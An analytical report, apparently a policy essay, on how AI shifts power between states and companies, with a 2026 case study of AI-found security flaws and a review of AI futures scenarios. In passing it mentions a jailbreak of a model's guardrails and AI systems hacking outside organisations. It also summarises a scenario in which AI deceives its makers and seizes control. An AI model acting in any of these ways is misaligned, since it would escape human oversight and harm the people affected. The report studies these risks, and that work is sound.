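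How long these defences last depends on whether AI progress outpaces the defender's ability to adapt. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. That would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol. This is only an illustration, and AI might speed up research into quieter submarines just as much. But a navy can't rebuild its fleet every few years, so whoever improves sensors and software can move faster than whoever has to replace submarines.

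Winter-Levy thinks political and institutional limits would remain even in a very fast takeoff, because armed forces have to test a new capability, train with it and revise their plans before they use it. For now, even a country with a secure lead can't do as it likes with a nuclear rival. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. A hundredfold lead in output, as in Sytsma's simulations, might not change that.

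This ought to make preventive war less attractive, provided the declining state knows it would keep its most important protection. Brundage warns that if a government believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons, it may feel it has to strike first, even on incomplete information. Secret progress in analysing satellite data could frighten a rival that overestimates it, or leave a rival vulnerable if it never finds out.

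### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments expect a transformative technology but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more visible race would shorten this period. Once AGI exists, it could help governments predict how a rival will interpret a blockade or sanction, which would make unintended war less likely. She imagines governments and companies building separate simulation systems that follow the same testing rules.

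Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. Companies under pressure cut corners. They used to hold some models back for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only a few days or weeks. The leading companies stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He expects the same pressure on armed forces, and fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human understands what is happening. Nuclear deterrence took years of diplomacy to become fairly stable, while an AI lead can change within weeks.

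The disagreement depends on how much a faster transition raises the annual risk of war. Suppose, hypothetically, that a slow transition carries a 2% risk each year for 20 years, which adds up to about 33%. A fast transition that takes three years would have a lower total risk, about 27%, if the annual risk were 10%, but a higher one, about 39%, if it were 15%. Kreps's argument therefore requires the annual risk to stay low during a fast transition, and she assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress for that. She admits that a government which discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't.

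Transparency prevents wars that start from a mistake, but it can't by itself prevent a war over a large and rapid shift in power that both sides correctly foresee. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the declining state fights because it knows exactly what is coming. Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better than people by the end of 2027. Forecasts from late 2026 are much closer to Brundage's, so the long wait that Kreps feared now looks less likely, whether or not anyone tries to shorten it.

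Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that the uncertainty that worries Kreps gives governments a reason to prefer cooperation, because they can't be confident of winning a race. He argues that no government can know its rival's capabilities, or even how much of its own secret work the rival has seen. In 2023, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. If the uncertainty disappears and one side concludes that it is losing, it might do something extreme, such as setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy inland data centres hundreds of kilometres away.

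Uncertainty protects peace only if it makes the expected loss small enough. Suppose a declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now, and its odds are equally likely to fall to 20% or stay the same. Fighting now is worth 0.5 to it. If it can set the terms of peace, peace is worth 0.55 on average, so it waits. If its rival sets them, peace is worth 0.37, so it attacks, even though its odds might not have fallen. Drexler's case for cooperation is therefore strongest while the two sides are roughly equal. Early steps such as joint work on verification would be much harder to agree on later.

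### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before anyone else. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too, and that they could not rely on Soviet promises about their use. They considered preventive war and decided against it, which suggests that an expected loss of power is not enough by itself to cause war.

One reason is that the advantage was smaller than it sounds. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, none of them assembled. It could have destroyed cities, but the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response. Another reason is that American leaders never believed they were within months of losing the advantage. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the first test came in August 1949. In terms of the formula,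 war would have done great damage, and the expected fall in power in the next period was small.

In the Rodriguez interview, Winter-Levy stresses political reasons. American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want another war or the blame for starting one. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) finds that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war, and that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. That record covers only full-scale war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, so democracies have evidently been willing to attack a weapons programme when the target couldn't respond with nuclear weapons.

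The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than its leaders had hoped. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own, and the Americans responded with an airlift. Two years earlier, the United States had proposed putting atomic energy under international control. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Each feared that if it went first, the other would keep its advantage, and the talks failed because of this commitment problem.

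The case is evidence that a government with a large temporary lead in AI may leave its rival alone. It is weaker evidence that the government would refrain from sabotage, because corrupting a training run would kill nobody and might never become public, so the moral and political objections that held back a nuclear attack would count for much less. Governments may also expect an AI lead to change within months, which would create an urgency that American leaders never felt in the 1940s.

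### What the United States and China said in 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI in the autumn of 2026, with modest results so far. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

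The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. Presidents Biden and Xi had set some precedent in 2024 by agreeing that humans should control nuclear weapons.

The incident channel could be the most useful result. If one of the American AI systems that hacked outside organisations that summer had broken into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could have stopped them from retaliating. Such a channel reduces the risk of war by mistake, but it does not address a shift in power that both sides understand. Neither government has publicly agreed to limit how fast it advances or to let the other inspect its projects.

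The talks show that both governments see risks they would rather not face alone, but not that either believes it is about to lose permanently. A government that believed this would probably demand limits on its rival's computing power, threaten particular data centres, or hurry to move its own data centres underground. Its public statements might change last, since a state preparing to sabotage a rival has good reason to keep talking.

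## A worked case from 2026: AI that finds security flaws before they can be fixed

Over about seven months in 2026, the ability to find and exploit software flaws passed from one company to its chosen partners, came under a government's control, and then reached anyone with the hardware to run a very large model. The main dates are public, so an analyst can check who had the ability first, how long they had it alone, who could take it away from them, and how much others had repaired before it spread.

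### A company chooses whom to protect

On April 7, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million of free use. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so it must have existed by March.

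For the next two months, Anthropic decided whose software would become safer first. Its partners could repair their products before criminals had a comparable model, while a bank outside the programme had to wait. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

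On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The company wanted defenders to use that time.

### The government takes control of access

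Anthropic kept control of the list for only ten more days. On June 12, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was for selected organisations. Fable 5, released earlier that week, was a version for the general public with guardrails to prevent hacking. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company complied by shutting off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models were unaffected, so partners presumably kept the older Mythos Preview.

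The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and people have since offered several reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's guardrails. It replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the warning came from Amazon, and that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

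Politics may have played a part too. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) raised the possibility of retribution, which Sacks denied.

More than one of these reasons may have applied. A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why the government also blocked Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. Fear of Chinese access explains that better. It also better explains why the ban applied to foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily. But export-control law is about foreigners, and officials who wanted to act that evening may simply have used the law they had.

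OpenAI's experience suggests that retribution wasn't the government's only motive. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI released it to a short, government-approved list on June 26. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Still, OpenAI only had to stagger a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using.

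On the same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again. The government did not say how it had chosen them. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after shutting it off.

The government had gained a say over the leading models without building one or passing a law. Weeks earlier, the president had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which says Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic had only ever been able to choose its users because the government allowed it, and the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

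### What allies could and couldn't do

Friendly countries lost access overnight, and the approvals of June 26 covered only American institutions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option". In early July, the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos. In the meantime it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

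At the start of June, before the order, the European Union had launched its plan to depend less on foreign technology, so the order can at most have strengthened a case that Europeans were already making. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says downloadable Chinese models could be an attractive back-up for some purposes. But he thinks no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider. The allies' complaint gave them little leverage, at least in the short run.

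### The flaws pile up

Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start, so its success depends on how many flaws they fixed before attackers caught up. Outsiders can measure this only for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what its models have found there, and as of November 2 it showed:

| Stage | Number |
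|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a much lower count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws. He found 217 fixes in the public ledger that accompanies the dashboard, and another 4,866 flaws that had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two counts. Maintainers have released patches for 629 flaws, whether or not they replied to the report, but only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger withholds a flaw's details until the time allowed for a private repair has run out, which may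 be why its labels lag behind the patches.

So maintainers had fixed either 4% or 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The higher figure is probably more accurate, though a patch protects only people who install it.

The trend is worse than either percentage suggests. The security site Openwall (2026) preserved the dashboard's figures for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 more a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the number of unpatched flaws tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the list even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

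But many of the waiting reports may be wrong. Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087. Anthropic sent the rest straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for everything. The lead developer of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could follow, he rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Software as heavily inspected as curl probably produces more false alarms than most. Even so, someone has to read each report to find out whether it is false, and volunteers' time is scarce. Because so many reports were arriving, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since October 26, so attackers can read about some flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

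Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source projects can. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, roughly 30 times the open-source rate. Anthropic said this was because the companies were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slow process of private disclosure.

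AI was not yet reliable at fixing security flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. Their paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, reports that both models rarely succeeded. The models often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or wrote code that passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. A test on six difficult flaws doesn't show how well models fix easy ones, and many Glasswing partners do use Mythos to write patches. But the result supports the view that AI became able to find flaws before it became able to fix them without expert help.

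The backlog also gives Anthropic an unusual power. The company says many flaws that it or its security firms have confirmed are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. For a while, Anthropic therefore knows about flaws in widely used software that the software's maintainers don't. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which lets it prove later what it knew and when. The fingerprints don't protect anyone if a thief or a spy agency gets the list of flaws.

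### How long before others had it

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. To say how long Anthropic's exclusive window lasted, we need to know whether Kimi is as good at hacking as Mythos. Three sets of results seem to answer that, but they come from different tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
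| British and American assessment, July | Turn known flaws into working attacks | Kimi K3: 32.2% | 76.2% on average for the best |
| Moonshot's own test, October | Exploit recently published flaws, with three attempts each | Kimi K3: 33.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 81% | Ahead of Kimi, according to Moonshot |
| British network simulation, December | Break into a small company's network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 attempts |

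The 81% and the 76.2% come from different tests, so they don't show that Kimi had overtaken the Americans by October. The 76.2% comes from an assessment by two governments, reported by Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The 81% comes from a company testing its own product on tasks it had selected. The older Kimi K3 scored almost the same in both tests, which makes the scores look more comparable than they are. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that outsiders can't check Moonshot's key claim, that its model remains behind American ones.

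Moonshot's test is more useful for comparing Moonshot's models with each other. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing hacking material from training lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by only 9.5 points, a small part of its improvement over Kimi K3. The drop also means that Moonshot has had a model in-house that is better at hacking than the one it gave away.

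The December simulation allows a direct comparison because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both models with the same tools, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). AISI also switched off Mythos 5's safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower its score. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither could break into the most difficult network. The title of AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is fair, but ten attempts are very few. A model whose true success rate is anywhere from about 7% to 56% could plausibly produce either score.

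On this evidence, a downloadable model matched Mythos 5 about five months after its release and seven months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. Seven months is probably an upper limit, because another downloadable model may have matched the Preview sooner. On Moonshot's test, for instance, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7%, higher than Kimi.

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was much shorter and may have lasted only a few weeks. AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen, both in the spring of 2026.

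The comparison is still imperfect because AISI tested whether a model could break into a network, while Glasswing was mainly about finding previously unknown flaws. A model can be good at one and mediocre at the other. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so the results don't show that Kimi could defeat an alert security team. Such attacks are cheap, though. Each successful one in the tests cost about $42, and Kimi never refused, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

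So when Moonshot released its weights in early November, about seven in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. Attackers can't read the unpatched flaws in the ledger, so they have to find them themselves. But defenders had spent most of their head start finding, checking and reporting flaws, and had fixed comparatively few outside the partner companies.

How Moonshot caught up is disputed. According to Forkast, White House official Michael Kratsios has alleged that the company secretly used answers from Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to train Kimi K3. If that is true, selling Fable to the public helped shorten Anthropic's lead. Training on Fable's answers would not explain the later jump in hacking skill, which Moonshot attributes to broad training on code and security tasks.

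### A secret about encryption

In December it emerged that the two leading American companies and the US government had shared a more sensitive secret. Encryption scrambles messages, payments and medical records so that only the intended recipient can read them. Some encryption relies on mathematical problems that people had believed were too hard to solve.

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned |
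|---|---|---|
| "Recent months" before December | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, and then the US government | Weaknesses in some encryption that protects the internet |
| December 2 | The public | AI companies had made discoveries that affect some encryption now in use |
| December 5 | The public | Which companies they were, that the weaknesses are mathematical, and that the newest American standards are unaffected |

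Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected systems, and they are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret.

The order of arrival favoured defenders in this case because replacement encryption standards already existed when the AI models found the weaknesses, whereas nobody can patch a software flaw before finding it. Mathematicians had designed these standards, which rely on different mathematics, to withstand future quantum computers. But few organisations have finished switching to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The official American and British goal is the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). If they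 meet their target, the companies that know what the weaknesses are will be protected more than three years before the deadline for everyone else.

The danger in those years depends on how soon others find the same weaknesses. Two companies did so independently within months, which suggests it didn't take unusual luck. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects downloadable models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027. If such models could find the weaknesses too, anyone who waited until 2031 would be exposed for years. But the companies haven't said how much their own experts contributed, and an attacker with the same model might lack that help.

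Switching late also does not protect old messages that have already been collected. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Any such data that American agencies have collected and stored would be unprotected too. Nothing public suggests that these agencies have used the new weaknesses, but they were among the first to learn of them, and other governments had no way to check whether they had used them.

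Anthropic has since tightened access, announcing on December 8 that no customer may use Claude to help break encryption. According to Martin, this followed reports of NSA pressure on AI companies to limit such research. The ban makes misuse harder, but independent researchers also lose a tool for testing the systems everyone relies on. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, cited in the joint statement, argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

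### Who gained, who lost and why

The table's last column shows what seems to have mattered most for each actor: the order in which capabilities arrived, the speed at which they spread, or the rules on who could use them.

| Actor | What it gained | What it lost | How long it lasted | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Choice of whom to protect, and early knowledge of thousands of flaws | Fable sales in June, and full control over its releases | Sole control of access lasted about two months | Access |
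| US government | Influence over releases, and early knowledge of the encryption weaknesses | Some of its allies' trust | Continuing | Access |
| Partner companies | A head start on repairing their own products | Mythos 5, for at least two weeks | At most seven months after the announcement | Access |
| Allies | Places in Glasswing for some organisations | Both new models, without warning | Almost three weeks for Fable, longer for EU institutions seeking Mythos | Access |
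| China | A home-grown model that matches Mythos 5 | Several months in which only American companies had such models | The gap with Mythos 5 closed in about five months | Speed |
| Attackers | A cheap model that refuses nothing, while most reported open-source flaws are unpatched | Flaws that partners repaired first | Since early November | Order |
| Ordinary users | Safer products from partner companies | Fable for 19 days, and more exposure through unpatched open-source software | The exposure could last for years | Order |

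Who had access to the models explains most of what happened up to July, and the order and speed of progress explain most of what happened afterwards. An export order can stop an American company from serving foreigners, but it can't recall a model that anyone can download from a Chinese company. The US government's control was strongest while the capability was scarce. It will be strong again for the next scarce capability, which is already emerging, since OpenAI's newest models have broken into the simulated network that both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed to break into.

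Anthropic's gains and losses are closer to even than they look. It lost an argument with the government and 19 days of sales, but by October it was choosing its own users again, with three levels of access for security professionals. Ordinary users are probably safer than a year ago if their browser is up to date, but not if their router never gets updates. Fable's return also had a drawback for them, because some routine work, including coding and debugging, now goes to the older Opus 4.8 instead of the restored model, according to RANE (2026).

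The column of explanations is a judgement, because nobody can rerun 2026 with an immediate public release or without Glasswing. The small number of known attacks doesn't settle whether withholding Mythos worked. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity finds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders repaired the important flaws in time. Neither reading covers the thousands of flaws still secret, or any attacks nobody has noticed.

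Other capabilities may not follow the same path. Software is unusual because its owners can use the attacker's tool to find their own weaknesses, then send a repair to millions of machines within days. People can't be protected against a new biological virus that way. The American government could also act within an evening because the first to have the capability was an American company, which ran the model on servers it could switch off. If a foreign intelligence service had been first, Washington might not have known the capability existed.

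## Building scenarios and testing them in exercises

Judgements about order, speed and control can each be reasonable and still contradict one another. For example, an analyst might expect one company to build a year's lead in secret and a rival state to sabotage that company as soon as it pulls ahead, but the rival can do this only if it knows about the lead. Writing a scenario, a dated account of one possible future, exposes such conflicts because the author has to decide what every actor knows and does at each moment.

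### From judgements to a scenario

The author first picks the few variables that change who gains power. The test is to reverse a variable and see whether the winner changes. Suppose an American company builds an AI in January 2028 that can do most AI research on its own. Two variables matter a great deal here:

| Who decides how the AI is used | Rivals catch up in 3 months | Rivals catch up in 12 months |
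|---|---|---|
| The company | Several AI companies and their customers gain | The company's leaders gain |
| The government | Officials gain power over AI companies, but little over other states | The head of government and the security services gain, at home and abroad |

The exact month of arrival fails the test, because moving it from January to June changes nothing in the table.

The next step is to set the order in which capabilities arrive and the speed of progress. In this example, AI next becomes much better at hacking, in April 2028, and general-purpose robots don't arrive until 2031. If the company's pace doubles, a twelve-month lead equals 24 months of progress at the old pace. The scenario should also give each capability separate dates for arrival and deployment.

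The author then writes down what each actor knows and could do at each step. In April the company can sell its AI, keep it or brief the government. Officials may have heard only rumours, and they can inspect the company, take it over or do nothing. China's leaders can try to steal the model, offer talks or sabotage a data centre, and employees can leak information. After choosing an option for each actor, the author checks whether anyone else would respond before the next step.

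Finally, the scenario writer names signs that would help tell one path from another because they are much more likely on one than on the other. Suppose a company that plans to keep its AI for itself would stop releasing its best models 80% of the time, and a company that plans to sell its AI would do so 20% of the time. If both plans seemed equally likely beforehand, a halt in releases would raise the probability that the company plans to keep its AI from 50% to 80%. A record benchmark score would appear on both paths, so it wouldn't help tell them apart.

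Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would make slow timelines hard to defend: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both concern speed, so an analyst needs separate signs for control, such as whose approval a company needs before it can use its newest model. Sarma and colleagues also think officials have made little use of forecasts because they can't learn from a bare probability what their own decisions would change. They recommend conditional questions. An analyst could ask, for example, how much less likely the company's leaders are to gain power if the government starts inspections in April.

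### Crossing speed with concentration

Published scenarios differ in what they vary and what they hold fixed. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, varies the speed of progress and the number of leading developers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* fixes the order and speed of progress and varies one decision late in the scenario. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, assumes rapid progress and varies how governments respond.

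CFG's *The future of AI* (2025) contains five scenarios with two endings each. The table covers the first three scenarios.

| Scenario | Ending | Who gains | Assumption that produces the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter | Ordinary users and small developers | A huge training run brings only modest gains |
| Plateau | Decentralised mayhem | Criminal hackers, then companies that sell defences | The run succeeds, and a downloadable model matches it four months later |
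| Big AI | The agent economy | American companies, with a share for Europe and for small firms | Europe has a competitive model of its own |
| Big AI | Silicon blackmail | Five American companies | Europe has no substitute |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia | A few licensed companies | A worldwide licensing system holds |
| Diplomacy | Unstable pause | Nobody for long, as the great powers resume their rivalry | Trust between governments breaks down |

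The remaining scenarios are Arms Race and Take-off. Arms Race ends in war or a lasting stand-off. Take-off ends either with AI systems trying to consolidate power for themselves or with many developers around the world having advanced AI.

The two Big AI endings are the most useful pair for studying power, because American companies threaten to leave Europe in both. In the agent economy, one of the five companies leaves and Europeans switch to other suppliers. In silicon blackmail, the withdrawal leaves Europe scrambling to keep basic digital services running. AI is about equally capable in both, so the difference comes from access. America's allies were closer to silicon blackmail in June 2026, when they lost access to Fable 5 overnight.

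CFG's two axes only partly explain how it arrived at its five scenarios. CFG acknowledges that it did not define the axes precisely and placed the scenarios on them only approximately. It started from 25 factors and kept nine that mattered for decisions and were reasonably independent. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, and applying CFG's four rules for discarding combinations leaves 210. Staff used their judgement to cut these to about ten, and 20 outside experts helped revise them. CFG deliberately gave the scenarios no probabilities.

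Some of the combinations CFG discarded could still happen. One rule excludes futures in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China. Both would be true if the front-runner were Chinese, so the rule removes that future unless there is an international agreement. Another rule excludes futures in which powerful models can be downloaded but aren't misused on a large scale. CFG excluded these because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered them unlikely.

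The world of December 2026 may be in that discarded group. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in Britain's hacking tests, and nobody has publicly reported misuse close to CFG's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. But Kimi has been available for only a month, so such misuse could still occur.

Events since CFG finished its scenarios in April 2025 have also made both of its gradual ones less plausible. In Plateau, progress stalls by late 2026. In Big AI, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, but Kimi's results make a gap that large hard to believe. The fast scenarios now deserve more attention from planners.

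### One detailed path

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a single story in *AI 2027* about a fictional company called OpenBrain. They began with the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, starting over from scratch many times until they found the story plausible. They later added a more hopeful ending based on roughly the same premises.

OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By mid-2026 the best Chinese company is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government then begins to merge the country's AI research into one project, and in early 2027 its spies steal an OpenBrain model. By the autumn OpenBrain has AI that outperforms every human researcher, and evidence that this AI is deceiving its makers. A committee of company leaders and officials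 has to decide whether to slow down.

If the committee carries on, the AI takes control and humanity dies out. If it slows down, OpenBrain builds superintelligence that obeys, and the committee gains more power than any government has ever had. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, summarize the endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

Voters, courts and allied governments have little influence in either ending. Much of the reason is speed, since the decisive events take less than a year and a court case can take longer. The rest is that one company is ahead. If three companies were within weeks of each other, a committee at one of them could not stop the race or gain control of the world by winning it. The better ending also depends on the technical assumption that researchers can make AI obedient within a few months once they slow down.

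### Four government strategies

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) sort futures by what governments do. The risk ratings below are theirs, and the second column follows from their descriptions. "Lock-in" means that a harmful order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Strategy | Who gains most | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
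|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: states build the means to stop AI development together, then use them | States that run the monitoring | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project: Washington races to control AI worldwide | The American government, or whoever controls it | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: companies develop AI with little interference | AI companies, and criminals who can use open models | High | High | Medium | Medium |
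| Threat of sabotage: states keep each other's progress slow | States able to disrupt their rivals | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour the halt. They admit that it would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. They rate its risk of war as low, but they seem to assume that the major powers would join willingly, because forcing an unwilling nuclear power to stop could start a war.

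All four ratings for loss of control depend on the belief that superintelligence is close and that nobody knows how to control it. Someone who expected AI to be obedient would rate the national project much safer on that risk, but would have more reason to worry about who gives the AI its orders.

Barnett and Scher also expect countries to move from one strategy to another, and doubt that a light touch can last once AI becomes militarily important. The events of June 2026 support their view, because the US government abandoned its light touch within a day and later partly returned to it. An analyst should therefore treat the strategies as stages a country can pass through, and ask what would trigger each change.

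### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* contains predictions about dates and predictions about who will have control. They have done differently so far.

| Kind | In *AI 2027* | In reality by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Coding agents start to change programming in 2025 | Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release |
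| Date | AI makes the leader's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026 | METR's October estimate for Anthropic implies that they were improving two to three times as fast, mostly because of AI |
| Control | One company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | First place among released models changed hands within weeks |
| Control | The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Kimi matched Mythos 5 at hacking after about five months |
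| Control | China begins to merge its AI research in mid-2026 | Moonshot and Alibaba were still releasing separate models, and Moonshot gave its weights away |

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 35 months, until about March 2028. The autumn's evidence suggests that events have since moved closer to the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027, which is close to what METR's estimate implies for Anthropic. The group's forecasts have also moved closer again to the scenario's dates.

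Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents and "something like the fight over Fable". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the scenario, so this isn't an independent assessment. The second claim is also generous, because the scenario has officials tighten their control over the leading company in late 2027, after its AI starts to outperform human researchers. The real government acted more than a year earlier, over hacking.

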